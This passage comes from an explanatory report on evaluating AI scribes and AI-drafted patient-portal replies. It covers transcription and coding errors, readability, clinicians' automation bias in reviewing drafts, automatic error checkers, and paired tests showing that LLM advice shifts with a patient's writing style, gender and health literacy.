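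Number and unit errors can be just as serious. In another of the noisy recordings, "3 or 4 flights of stairs" became "three or four steps", which made mild breathlessness look like severe disability. "The last two hours" became "the last two days", which could make sudden, intense pain seem less urgent. A wrong unit can change a dose a thousandfold, for example if 50 micrograms of the thyroid hormone levothyroxine becomes 50 milligrams. A check against the usual dose range would catch that mistake. It might miss 15 mg of hydralazine in place of 50 mg, so the software should also compare the dose with the prescription.

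Jiang and colleagues had the LLM quote the transcript for each important statement and deleted statements without a matching quote. This cut the share of write-ups with a high-risk error from 40.4% to 33.5% with loud, steady noise, and from 91.5% to 71.0% with loud background speech. The method can remove statements that the LLM invents, but it can't repair a faulty transcript. If the speech software drops the "no" from "no chest pain", the LLM can still quote "chest pain" word for word. So testers should check the recording most closely where the patient denies a symptom or someone mentions a number.

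### Diagnosis codes

American hospitals use ICD-10-CM, a list of more than 70,000 codes, to record diagnoses for billing and statistics. Some AI scribes suggest codes along with the note. If a code is wrong, the patient's record can list a disease she doesn't have, even if the note itself is correct.

Early LLMs were poor at medical coding. In December 2023, Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues gave GPT-4 the descriptions of 15,950 codes and asked for the matching codes (*Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, 2024). It gave the exact code for 33.9%, and some of its wrong answers were codes that do not exist. It did much better on common diagnoses, with 78% of its answers correct or equivalent in a sample weighted towards codes that the hospital used often. The task was artificial, since ordinary software can look up a code from its description. Mount Sinai, the researchers' health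 system, warned that LLMs might do worse in real use.

Newer models often get the broad diagnosis right but miss the details. When ChatGPT-5 coded 2,738 fictitious radiology reports, it chose the exact code for just over half and did better on the broader category, according to *ChatGPT-5 may speed up radiology ICD-10 coding*. In an August 2026 study of three orthopaedic procedures, LLMs chose the right procedure code 91.5% of the time but the right diagnosis code only 23.9% of the time, according to HCC Buddy's *In a coding study, AI hit 91.5% on CPT*. With only three procedures, the models probably had few procedure codes to choose from, which would help explain the gap. The most common problem was coding the side of the body. Carpal tunnel syndrome, for example, is G56.01 on the right, G56.02 on the left and G56.00 if the side is unspecified.

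Further training makes LLMs much better at assigning common medical codes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, trained a small LLM on hospital notes and their codes. For the 50 most common codes, its score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 18.2 to 72.6 out of 100. On a second set of notes with the full range of codes, their best version scored 58.7, but only 21.2 when rare diagnoses counted as much as common ones. In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026), training raised a larger model's score on synthetic notes from 0.180 to 0.704 out of 1. The model scored 0.864 when it only had to find the broad category.

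Another remedy is to let the LLM look up candidate codes before choosing one. Mount Sinai was piloting this method in its EHR in 2025, according to AJMC (2025).

Human coders also make mistakes, or at least disagree. HCC Buddy's *General-purpose AI coded complex surgery at 5% to 12.5% exact-match* reports a test on the procedure codes for 120 operations, in which one missing or extra code made the whole case wrong. Outside auditors matched the full reference set in 42.5% of cases, GPT-5 in 35.8% and a specially trained tool in 86.7%. For the most complex operations, the auditors matched it in 22.5% of cases and GPT-5 in 12.5%.

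Evidence from clinics is more reassuring. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes two studies of AI scribes. In a randomised trial, compliance with ICD-10 billing rules improved with a scribe. In a study of 1,565 physicians, insurers did not reject more claims after doctors adopted one. But an insurer may pay a claim that contains the wrong diagnosis. To find such errors, a clinic can have two human coders independently code a sample of notes and compare their codes with the AI's. It should count codes for the wrong disease separately from codes that omit details, such as the side of the body affected.

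### Correct replies that patients can't understand

A medically accurate reply can still fail if the patient doesn't understand it. Hu and colleagues report that the usable AI drafts in the New York University study were longer and more complex than the replies staff had written. Doctors who review drafts may not notice jargon because they already know the words.

Hospitals often estimate how hard a text is with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which gives the American school grade a reader would need:

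0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The formula measures only length, so it can miss the real problem. To a clinician, "Hold your dose tonight" means that the patient should skip it, but a patient could easily take it to mean the opposite. The sentence has four words and five syllables:

0.39 × 4 + 11.8 × 5/4 − 15.59 = 0.7

"Do not take your tablet tonight" is much clearer, but it has six words and eight syllables, so it scores 2.5, almost two grades harder. A clinic should therefore use the formula to find long, dense drafts and look for jargon separately. Jargon includes everyday words with a special medical meaning, such as "negative", which is often good news in a test result.

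Asking the LLM for plain language helps. Hu and colleagues describe a study of ten questions about breast reconstruction. The clinicians' answers were easier to read than the chatbots', but prompting made the chatbots' answers more readable. The study measured readability with a formula, so it doesn't show whether patients understood the answers better.

Simplifying a reply can also change its meaning, as in these invented examples.

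| Accurate reply | Simplified reply | What the patient might do |
|---|---|---|
| "Your sodium is low, probably because of the new tablet." | "Your salt is low." | Eat more salt, which can raise her blood pressure |
| "The lump is unlikely to be cancer, but you need a biopsy to be sure." | "The lump is not cancer, but we would like one more test." | Skip the biopsy |
| "Take one tablet for pain if you need it, up to three a day." | "Take one tablet three times a day." | Take tablets when she has no pain |

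Each simplified reply is easier to read, and a reviewer who saw only that version would probably rate it well. Reviewers should check it against the original to make sure it keeps every number, condition, warning and expression of doubt. If a technical term matters, the reply can keep it and explain it: "Your sodium, a mineral in your blood, is low. This is probably from the new tablet, so please don't eat extra salt."

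Patients can test the wording of drafts. Hu and colleagues describe a primary care project in which five patient advisors assessed drafts alongside physicians, and they reported better tone and overall quality after staff revised the prompt. A clinic could also ask a few patients to read a draft and explain in their own words what they would do next. If one says she would take a dose she is supposed to skip, the clinic needs to change the wording, whatever its reading grade level.

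## Reviewing drafts before they are sent or signed

Some faulty drafts will reach clinicians no matter how carefully a health system tests its tools. Clinician review is the main safeguard against these drafts, and the clinician who sends the reply or signs the note is usually legally responsible for it. Few studies have measured how many errors clinicians catch.

### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

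The most direct test comes from MedStar Health, whose researchers also tested AI scribes with scripted visits. In a 2025 paper in npj Digital Medicine, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft to edit and "send". It was a simulation, so no patient received the replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

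- a misspelled medicine name
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- general advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood

Of the 20 physicians, 13 to 15 missed or insufficiently corrected each error, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Only five flagged the ketoacidosis. The average physician missed two thirds of the four faulty drafts, and one physician caught them all, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*.

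Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least four others must have edited each draft but left the error in. A hospital that treats edits as proof of careful review would have counted those physicians as careful.

Most participants were pleased with the tool. Nineteen found the drafts helpful, 18 trusted them and 15 thought they were safe to use. Since only one physician had caught every error, at least 14 of the 15 who thought the drafts were safe had sent a reply that contained an error.

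The study is too small to give a precise rate. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the share of all physicians who would miss it could plausibly be from 43% to 82%. The study's four errors also can't represent every kind of error, and some physicians may have noticed the misspelling and thought it too trivial to fix. Every message came with a draft, so nobody knows how many of these physicians would have missed the ketoacidosis while writing their own reply.

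The simulation may have understated or overstated how well physicians catch errors at work. They didn't know the patients and no real person was at risk, so they may have read less carefully than usual. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, and if errors are rarer in practice, clinicians have less reason to stay alert. People monitor a system less well as it becomes more reliable, which Biro and Ratwani call automation complacency in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*.

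### Automation bias in reading scans

The evidence of automation bias is stronger in radiology, because researchers can compare each reading with a known correct answer. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing breast images. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

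Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years' experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), and still got more than half of these cases wrong. But the table probably exaggerates the harm from bad suggestions, because good suggestions presumably raised the scores in the middle column. The radiologists might have scored less than 80% on their own. Sánchez adds that the AI made errors far more often than it would in clinical use and that the readings had no consequences for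 patients.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* does have a baseline, because nine doctors read the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI and only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable either way. Experience may therefore protect doctors better than the mammogram results suggest, at least when they can check the AI's claim by looking at the image.

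Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice lowered physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Hospitals should therefore not expect a "written by AI" label to stop clinicians from accepting errors in a draft.

### Why omissions are easy to miss

Omissions are harder for a clinician to catch than false statements, because a fluent draft gives little reason to look for what is missing. Even if everything in the draft about stomach viruses had been true, the draft would still have been dangerous for a child who needed emergency care.

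An eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers suggests how this happens. They examined 60 cases with and without AI. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also looked at these images less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The study was small and included more AI errors than usual, but it shows that a missing warning can mislead people as much as a false one.

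Yet the MedStar physicians caught about a quarter to a third of both omissions and factual errors (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*). The study had only four faulty drafts, so it couldn't have detected a modest difference between the two. Omissions are probably harder to catch in notes than in replies, because doctors usually check a scribe's note from memory, whereas the MedStar physicians had each patient's message in front of them.

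*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* reports on AI drafts written for real messages at Stanford. An automatic checker found 0.27 errors per draft among the 132 drafts that clinicians used, compared with 0.69 among the 1,438 they didn't. Clinicians avoided many drafts with obvious faults, such as the wrong name in the greeting or an incomplete answer. But failures to direct the patient to more urgent care were 1.1 percentage points more common in the drafts they used. That difference is one or two drafts at most, so it is only weak evidence that clinicians are more likely to miss subtle omissions than obvious faults.

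### An illustration of how many dangerous replies get through

This calculation is only illustrative because it combines figures from studies with different patients, software and definitions of error. Suppose a tool writes 10,000 drafts and clinicians use 20% of them, the average in Stanford's pilot. Suppose also that 7.1% of the used drafts are dangerous, the share of ratings in which oncologists in Boston saw a risk of severe harm, and that clinicians miss the danger in 70% of those, roughly the rate at MedStar.

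10,000 × 0.20 × 0.071 × 0.70 ≈ 99

About 99 dangerous replies would then reach patients. The table shows how much this number depends on the assumptions, most of which are invented.

| Scenario | Drafts used | Dangerous | Missed | Dangerous replies sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 20% | 7.1% | 70% | 99 |
| Clinicians avoid many of the bad drafts | 20% | 3.0% | 70% | 42 |
| Clinicians use far more drafts | 58% | 7.1% | 70% | 288 |
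| A tool ten times safer | 20% | 0.71% | 70% | 10 |
| The safer tool, but clinicians use more drafts and check them less | 58% | 0.71% | 90% | 37 |

The true figure could be far lower than 99. The Boston oncologists usually thought harm unlikely, and they were reading GPT-4's answers to cancer patients. Many portal messages are about things like refills, where a mistake is less likely to be serious. The second row is based on the assumption that the drafts clinicians use are safer than average by the same proportion as in Stanford's count of all errors. If dangerous errors are harder to spot than a wrong name, clinicians will avoid fewer of them.

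It could also be far higher. Clinicians in Groningen started from the draft in 58% of replies, nearly three times the rate at Stanford. The calculation also leaves out clinicians who read a draft and wrote their own reply but repeated the draft's mistake. In the last row, the tool makes a tenth as many dangerous errors, but the number that reach patients falls by less than two thirds because clinicians trust the tool more. A health system that switches to a better model should therefore re-measure how well its clinicians review drafts.

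Clinicians who write their own replies also make dangerous mistakes, so a fair estimate of the harm caused by AI would subtract those mistakes from each of these numbers.

In Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*, Danielle Bitterman, a researcher on the Boston study, called human review essential but said "it isn't a single solution". Software could also check each draft before the clinician sees it.

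### Stanford's automatic checker

Stanford researchers first made a list of errors to look for in AI drafts. Physicians and other researchers wrote 37 error codes. An LLM then labelled 1,000 real messages, with their drafts and the clinicians' replies, and proposed 13 more codes for errors the first 37 didn't cover. After a physician reorganised the list, it had 59 codes in five areas: clinical reasoning, communication, accessibility, bias, and privacy.

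The checker is an LLM that first classifies whether a draft contains an error and, if it does, assigns the matching error codes. In the improved version, the software also retrieves up to five similar past messages for the LLM, matched by physician, department and specialty, along with the replies clinicians sent. These can show, for instance, that the clinic usually asks patients with a certain symptom to come in the same day.

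A physician independently reviewed 100 drafts. The checker's codes exactly matched the physician's for 50 drafts when it used the past replies and for 33 when it did not. Even the 50 matches may overstate how well the checker finds errors, because the physician found none in 43 of the drafts, and agreeing that a draft has no errors counts as a match.

The counts of individual errors are more informative. With past replies, the checker reported 134 errors, but the physician had marked only 59 of them, so more than half of its warnings were false alarms by the physician's standard. It also missed 43 of the 102 errors the physician had marked, or about four in ten. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall in the same way as Dartmouth's editing measure, was 0.500, compared with 0.256 without past replies.

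One physician marked the errors used as the standard, and another might have marked different ones. The checker also performed worst where the clinic's own procedures mattered, partly because staff often know these rules without having written them down. It too often flagged instructions as unclear. A clinic could improve both the checker and the drafting tool by writing down rules such as who handles refill requests.

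### What AI checkers overlook in notes

For visit notes, an AI checker compares the scribe's note with the transcript. Fox and colleagues tested how well such checkers find omissions. They built 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. They removed a fact from one note in 298 of the pairs, and added or changed something in the rest. They then tested eight versions of a checker that differed in what it looked for, how it scored notes and how many times it read each one.

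The checkers scored the faulty note below the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs when something had been added or changed, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Ties counted as half, and 50% is what chance would give. In practice a checker has only one note to score, and none of the eight could reliably tell a note with an omission from a complete one without too many false alarms.

The likely reason is that a checker can compare each statement in a note with the transcript, but an omission leaves no statement to check. The best remedy, which Fox and colleagues tried in two ways, was to have the LLM list the important facts in the transcript and then check whether each one was in the note.

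| Method | Omissions caught | False alarms on complete notes | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps for listing, grading and checking facts | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| One prompt that asks for the same procedure | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

The more expensive method names the missing fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, so a doctor can check it in seconds. The cheaper method gives only a score, so the doctor has to find the problem herself. Both methods nearly always missed the omission when the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. If a penicillin rash is in the history but missing from the allergy list, the checker will probably treat the note as complete.

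These results come from notes with one planted error. On real scribes' notes, the more expensive method flagged 51.7% of notes with a known omission and 22.4% of notes in which the earlier audit had found nothing. If 150 of 1,000 notes had an important omission, about the rate in that audit, the checker would flag 78 of them and 190 of the other 850. Some of those 190 may contain omissions that the audit missed, but doctors who find nothing wrong after most warnings will soon ignore them.

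Fox's company sells such tools, but the study also reports a weakness in its own product. The instructions for one of the product's checkers stated that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line didn't help, but telling the checker to report important omissions raised the share of notes with omissions that it flagged from 13.1% to 25.6%, with no increase in false alarms. The choice of model also matters. A checker using a Gemini model, without listing the facts first, caught about 20% of notes with omissions and raised false alarms on about 2% of complete notes. A hospital should therefore ask which model a checker uses and whether its instructions tell it to report omissions.

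AI checkers are much better at judging what a summary does contain. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which a checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements in summaries of hospital stays. Checkers can still be too strict about visit notes. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) found that clinicians agreed with AI checkers on just over half of the sentences the checkers flagged as hallucinations. Most of the false alarms concerned ordinary clinical summarising, such as using the standard wording for a normal examination.

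### Practical aids for reviewers

Highlighting has the best evidence of any aid to clinician review. CARE, a tool from Stanford, highlights statements in a summary that the source may not support, and sentences in the source that seem important but are missing from the summary. The hospital sets the share of omissions the tool may miss, for example 15%, and the tool uses labelled examples to find the settings that meet this target with the fewest highlights. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the tool in 75 reviews by clinicians. Clinicians who had the source but not the tool found 50.4% of omissions. Reviews with the tool covered 79.0% and took no longer.

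The share that clinicians detected themselves rose only to 60.3%, so the rest of the gain apparently depends on them acting on the highlights. In conversations between doctors and patients, the tool highlighted 15 of 52 sentences on average, which a doctor might realistically read, but for one set of hospital discharge summaries it highlighted 236 of 359, which would save little reading. The 15% target is also an average across documents, so the tool could miss more for some groups of patients.

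Highlighting can also draw attention away from whatever the software leaves unmarked, as happened in the eye-tracking study, so linking every important statement to its source passage is safer than highlighting only the doubtful ones. A written explanation from the AI helps less. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can increase trust without helping the clinician tell whether the AI is right.

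Forced medication checks would require the clinician to confirm each drug and dose against the patient's list before sending the draft. Biro and Ratwani suggest a milder version, in which the software highlights drug names. Neither appears to have been tested in a published trial with AI drafts. The idea is still promising, because most of the MedStar physicians let a misspelled drug name through, and medication and allergy errors were the largest group in the scribe audit. Clinicians may get used to clicking "confirm" without reading, but software could reduce this risk by comparing the draft with the list and interrupting only when they differ.

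Shorter drafts give clinicians less to check, and Guo and colleagues report that AI drafts are generally longer than clinicians' replies. A doctor would probably notice a wrong dose more easily in 40 words than in 170, but the pilots measured time and editing, not how many errors clinicians caught. A hospital that asks for shorter drafts should also check that the LLM doesn't drop warnings about when to seek help.

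Training clinicians about AI may not be enough to protect them from its errors. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Those who received faulty LLM suggestions in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound ones. The training may have reduced the effect of the faulty suggestions, but the trial had no untrained group to test this.

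A clinic can withhold AI drafts for high-risk messages. It might send any message that mentions chest pain or suicidal thoughts straight to a nurse, without a draft. This prevents a reassuring draft from influencing the reply, but only if the software recognises the danger. A parent whose child has ketoacidosis may write only that the child keeps vomiting and is very thirsty. A rule broad enough to flag that message would also flag many about children with stomach viruses, but the only downside would be that clinicians write those replies themselves.

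A clinic could also hide every draft until the clinician has read the message and chosen how urgent it is. If she chooses "today" and the draft suggests an appointment next week, the software can flag the conflict. This follows Sánchez's advice to form a judgment before consulting the AI, but nobody has yet tested that approach for portal messages. It would add a few seconds per message, which matters because the drafts save so little time.

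One aid is unlikely to be enough, as the MedStar errors show. The experiment tested no aids, so the matches below between errors and aids are judgments about what might have worked.

| Error in the draft | Aid that might catch it | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled medicine | Comparison with the medication list | The list is out of date |
| Old vaccine advice | Link to the clinic's current guidance | Nobody has updated the guidance |
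| Possible blood clot | No draft for messages with warning signs | The patient describes the signs in unusual words |
| Ketoacidosis in a child | Clinician chooses the urgency first | The clinician also suspects a stomach virus |

A hospital can test these aids before launch by repeating the MedStar experiment with its own clinicians. It would plant known errors in drafts for old messages, randomly give half the clinicians the aid, and count how many errors each group leaves in its replies. It could also include some messages without drafts to measure how often the same clinicians make such mistakes on their own.

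## Comparing draft quality across groups of patients

An overall error rate can hide large differences between patients. A tool that makes errors in 7% of its drafts might make them in 6% of drafts for nine tenths of the patients and 16% for the remaining tenth.

A clinic can look for gaps in draft quality between groups of patients in two ways. It can compare error rates in drafts for real patients from each group. This shows whether one group gets worse drafts but not why, because the groups may differ in their illnesses and in what they ask about. The clinic can also run a paired test, which keeps the medical problem the same and changes who describes it, or how, to see whether the tool responds differently.

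### How a paired test works

The tester keeps a message's clinical facts fixed and changes one other thing, such as the patient's name, gender, race or writing style. The LLM answers both versions, and the tester counts how often the advice differs between them. These invented versions all come from the patient whose new blood pressure tablet makes her dizzy.

| Style | Message |
|---|---|
| Original | "I started the new tablet on Monday and I get dizzy when I stand up. Should I stop taking it?" |
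| Typos | "I startd the new tablet on Monday and I get dizy when I stand up. Shoud I stop taking it?" |
| Uncertain | "I started the new tablet on Monday and I think I maybe get a bit dizzy when I stand up. Should I stop taking it?" |
| Colourful | "Wow, I started the new tablet on Monday and I get really dizzy when I stand up! Should I stop taking it?" |

Rewriting a patient's message can accidentally change the facts. "Maybe get a bit dizzy" describes a milder symptom than "get dizzy", so a sensible doctor might also answer the two differently. Testers can check for this by asking clinicians to judge the versions too, as long as no clinician sees two versions of the same message.

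LLMs also often give different answers to the same message, so the tester has to run the original twice and subtract the changes that occur without any edit. Suppose the advice changes for 16 of 200 messages when the LLM answers the original again, and for 30 when it answers the version with typos. The typos account for about 14 changes, or 7% of messages.

The tester should also record the direction of each change. If 15 of the 30 changes were towards self-care and 15 were away from it, typos would make the advice less reliable but no less cautious on average. If 22 were towards self-care and 8 away from it, the tool would be recommending self-care to more patients when their messages contained typos. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven in only about one in 60 tests.

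### Typos, tone and advice to stay at home

The best-known paired test is *The Medium is the Message*, by Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They rewrote each of about 200 patient questions in nine ways. Some of the questions came from the Boston study of cancer messages and the rest from Reddit. Four LLMs, including GPT-4, answered every version. The researchers also used one of the four, Llama 3 8B, to record whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral.

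MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions of self-care for all nine rewrites. The paper's figure includes changes in either direction. The table shows each direction separately, in percentage points above the rate for repeated runs of the original question.

| Rewrite | Self-care advice changed | Changed to self-care | Wrongly changed to self-care |
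|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Average of all nine | 7.3 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

Colourful language had the largest effect, both on how often the advice changed and on how often it wrongly became "stay at home". Typos changed the advice about as often as the average rewrite did, but the shift towards self-care was small enough to be due to chance. The study gives good evidence that typos make an LLM's advice less stable, but little evidence that they make it tell more patients to stay at home.

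Women fared worse in several comparisons. When the text contained extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. Across most rewrites, they were also more likely to stop recommending a needed visit when the patient was a woman. Self-care advice was less stable for men, but the models wrongly told more women than men to manage at home.

Similar gaps appeared after the researchers removed every gender marker and grouped patients by the gender each model inferred. So leaving the patient's sex out of the prompt doesn't rule out a gender gap, because the LLM may respond to other cues in the patient's writing.

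Gourabathina and colleagues set out to show that advice changes, and they caution against expecting a particular rewrite to shift it consistently in one direction. The overall accuracy of the advice did not change, so a clinic that measured only accuracy would have missed the changes.

### Comparing models with clinicians

People also react to how a patient writes, so the same group then tested whether LLMs react more. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared how 36 medical students and four LLMs judged 800 versions of clinical cases. The researchers concluded that changes in gender and style affected the LLMs more than the students.

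That conclusion rests on a measure called mutual information, which captures how well the answer to one version predicts the answer to the other. The measure can understate the stability of a model that nearly always gives the same answer. A model that never recommended self-care would be perfectly stable, yet it would score zero because its answers never vary. The LLMs in this study recommended self-care for almost nobody, so their low scores may partly reflect their caution.

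The researchers also had GPT-4 turn case descriptions into simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient, then summarise them. Students who read the summaries recommended self-care over 30% more often than those who read the original cases, and recommended tests and referrals about 20% less often. The LLMs' advice hardly changed between the original cases and the summaries. The summaries may have left out or played down details that would have worried the students. If so, a doctor who relies on an AI-written note from an earlier visit could underestimate a problem in the same way.

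The group's largest study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), replaced the students with ten physicians, who had 12 years' experience on average. It compared them with five LLMs on 6,232 scenarios, of which the physicians judged 2,454. The study treated the majority view of three physicians on the original case as the correct answer. On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with that answer 91.7% of the time, and individual physicians did so 90.5% of the time.

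When the patient's language became more colourful, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 10 points, and the physicians' accuracy fell by about 7 points on average across the three questions. Part of both declines probably came from the choice of cases. The original set included exam cases, but only the Reddit and cancer questions had versions with a different tone.

A fairer comparison pairs each rewrite with its original and includes only cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same after the rewrite. On these cases, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 3.5 for Llama 3.3 70B, 13.0 for Qwen2.5 32B and 14.2 for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but this is weak evidence of their consistency because the researchers selected cases where their majority advice had not changed.

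MedGemma, Google's medical model, lost only 1.3 points, but it was the least accurate on the original cases, at 74.2%. A model that gives everyone the same poor advice will pass a paired test, so a clinic needs to check accuracy as well as stability.

The errors also went in the opposite direction from the first study's. These LLMs recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewrites made this worse. The two studies used different models and instructions, and the later rewrites were milder, adding words like "really" where the earlier ones had added "wow" and "woah". Any of these differences could explain the reversal. A hospital therefore can't tell from published studies whether its own tool would send too many anxious patients to the clinic or too few.

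### Stated race and ethnicity

Changing only the patient's race or ethnicity had little effect on the wording of discharge instructions written by four models, including GPT-4. *Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models* (Hanna, 2025) used data from 100 hospital encounters of patients with HIV. Each model wrote instructions for every encounter four times, with the patient listed as African American, Asian, Hispanic White or non-Hispanic White. The instructions did not differ clearly in tone, reading level or most common words across the four groups.

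This is reassuring about tone, but the study did not examine the advice. Two sets of instructions can be equally friendly and easy to read even if only one tells the patient when to come back. The analysis also compared the averages of the four groups instead of the four versions of each patient's instructions, which makes small differences harder to find. Hanna acknowledges that 100 encounters may have been too few.

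A larger study did find differences in wording. In *Dr. Bias*, Kondrup and Imouza (2025) had Llama 3 8B, a small model, answer 42,000 medical questions that each began with a short description of the patient. Answers for American Indian and Alaska Native patients were the hardest to read in every medical category. Answers for intersex patients were about two school grades harder to read than those for men or women, as measured by the Flesch-Kincaid formula.

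The two results are compatible. Hanna's study did not include Indigenous or intersex patients, and *Dr. Bias* had 42,000 answers, enough to detect even small differences. *Dr. Bias* was also not a strict paired test, because each group of patients had its own set of questions. Its average answers scored above grade 22, harder than almost anything a patient reads, so long lists or missing full stops may have inflated the readability scores. Neither study shows whether race changes the medical advice in a draft reply.

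### From tests of advice to draft replies

The MIT tests reduced each answer to three yes-or-no decisions. A real draft can recommend rest and also an appointment if things get worse, so a change from "no" to "yes" in the tests might be only a small shift of emphasis in a draft. Such tests can also miss differences between drafts, such as when both recommend an appointment but only one tells the patient to go to the emergency department if she faints.

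Draft tools also work with more information than the tests provided. Most of the test questions came from Reddit and gave only a few details about the patient, while a hospital's software adds medicines, test results and a recent note. A clear finding in the record, such as a very low sodium level, might keep the advice consistent however the patient writes, but nobody has published a paired test of a live drafting tool to check this.

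The closest evidence on written answers is *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested models released in 2026, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers wrote 60 low-risk health questions, on subjects such as the age limits for a vaccine, and varied the wording and language to make 4,320 prompts. Some versions used correct medical terms and clear structure. Others asked for the same information in the less technical, less organised way that people with low health literacy might use. (Health literacy is the ability to find, understand and use health information.)

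All five models gave slightly less useful answers to the second kind of question. These answers scored 0.12 points worse on a five-point scale of how much important content an answer left out or weakened, and they contained fewer concrete next steps. Casual language had no clear effect on how much content the answers left out, so the difference seems to come from signs of how much the patient knew.

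Two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers, so an audit that counts only false statements would have missed the gap. Reviewers need a list of what each reply should contain to find it, as they do when checking visit notes for omissions.

Xu and colleagues also tried instructing the models to keep the medical content the same however the user wrote. This reduced the loss of content by about 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen3.6-Plus, but slightly increased it for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These are averages over all the prompts, so they don't show that the gap between the two kinds of wording narrowed. A clinic could add a similar instruction to its prompt, but would have to test it on the model it uses.

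Clinician review is unlikely to close such gaps, because a clinician who reads one draft can't know that another patient with the same problem would have received a fuller one. To find the gaps, the clinic has to compare many drafts across groups of patients.

A health system can compare drafts across groups of patients by creating test patients in a copy of its EHR and sending rewritten versions of old messages through the complete tool. It should also record the category the software assigned to each message, since a typo in a drug's name might send a medication question to the wrong template. Reviewers who don't know which version of a message each draft answers can then record the urgency, warnings and questions in the draft.

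Staff should first check what the prompt contains. If the template never fetches the patient's race, changing that field in the record can't affect the draft. A first name in the greeting or a line in the latest clinical note might still reveal the patient's race.

### How staff respond to writing style

To judge a gap in the quality of AI drafts between groups of patients, a clinic also needs to know how its staff respond to the same patients without AI. The largest study of this covers 3,619,390 message threads that 511,020 adults sent to primary care clinicians at Mass General Brigham from 2021 to 2023. Medical Economics' *How patients write portal messages may decide whether their physician ever sees them* (2026) reports that in most of the practices, a nurse or medical assistant reads each message first and either answers it or forwards it. Someone on the care team replied to 77.5% of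 threads, and the clinician the patient had messaged replied to 32.0%.

Black patients were 3.7 percentage points less likely than White patients to get a reply from that clinician, after adjustment for their health, the practice and the time of the message. The gap in replies from anyone on the team was smaller, at 1.1 points. Lead author Mitchell Tang and his colleagues then used software to estimate how much of each gap came from what patients asked about and how much from how they wrote.

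| Comparison | Share of gap explained by style | Share explained by content |
|---|---|---|
| Black and White patients | 48.0% | 5.7% |
| Hispanic and White patients | 34.9% | Less than zero |
| High school and college education | 60.5% | 12.7% |
| Medicaid and commercial insurance | 42.8% | 10.1% |

A negative share means that Hispanic patients asked about things more likely to get a clinician's reply, so the content narrowed the gap. For Black patients, style accounts for about 1.8 of the 3.7 points.

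A message's opening line and length were most strongly associated with whether the clinician replied. Patients who began with the clinician's last name got a reply from that clinician 38.7% of the time, compared with 25.7% for those who used no greeting. Clinicians replied to 49.7% of messages of at least 200 words and 21.0% of those of 25 words or fewer. Messages with the word "please" got a reply from the clinician less often (26.8% against 33.8%), perhaps because people use it in routine requests such as refills.

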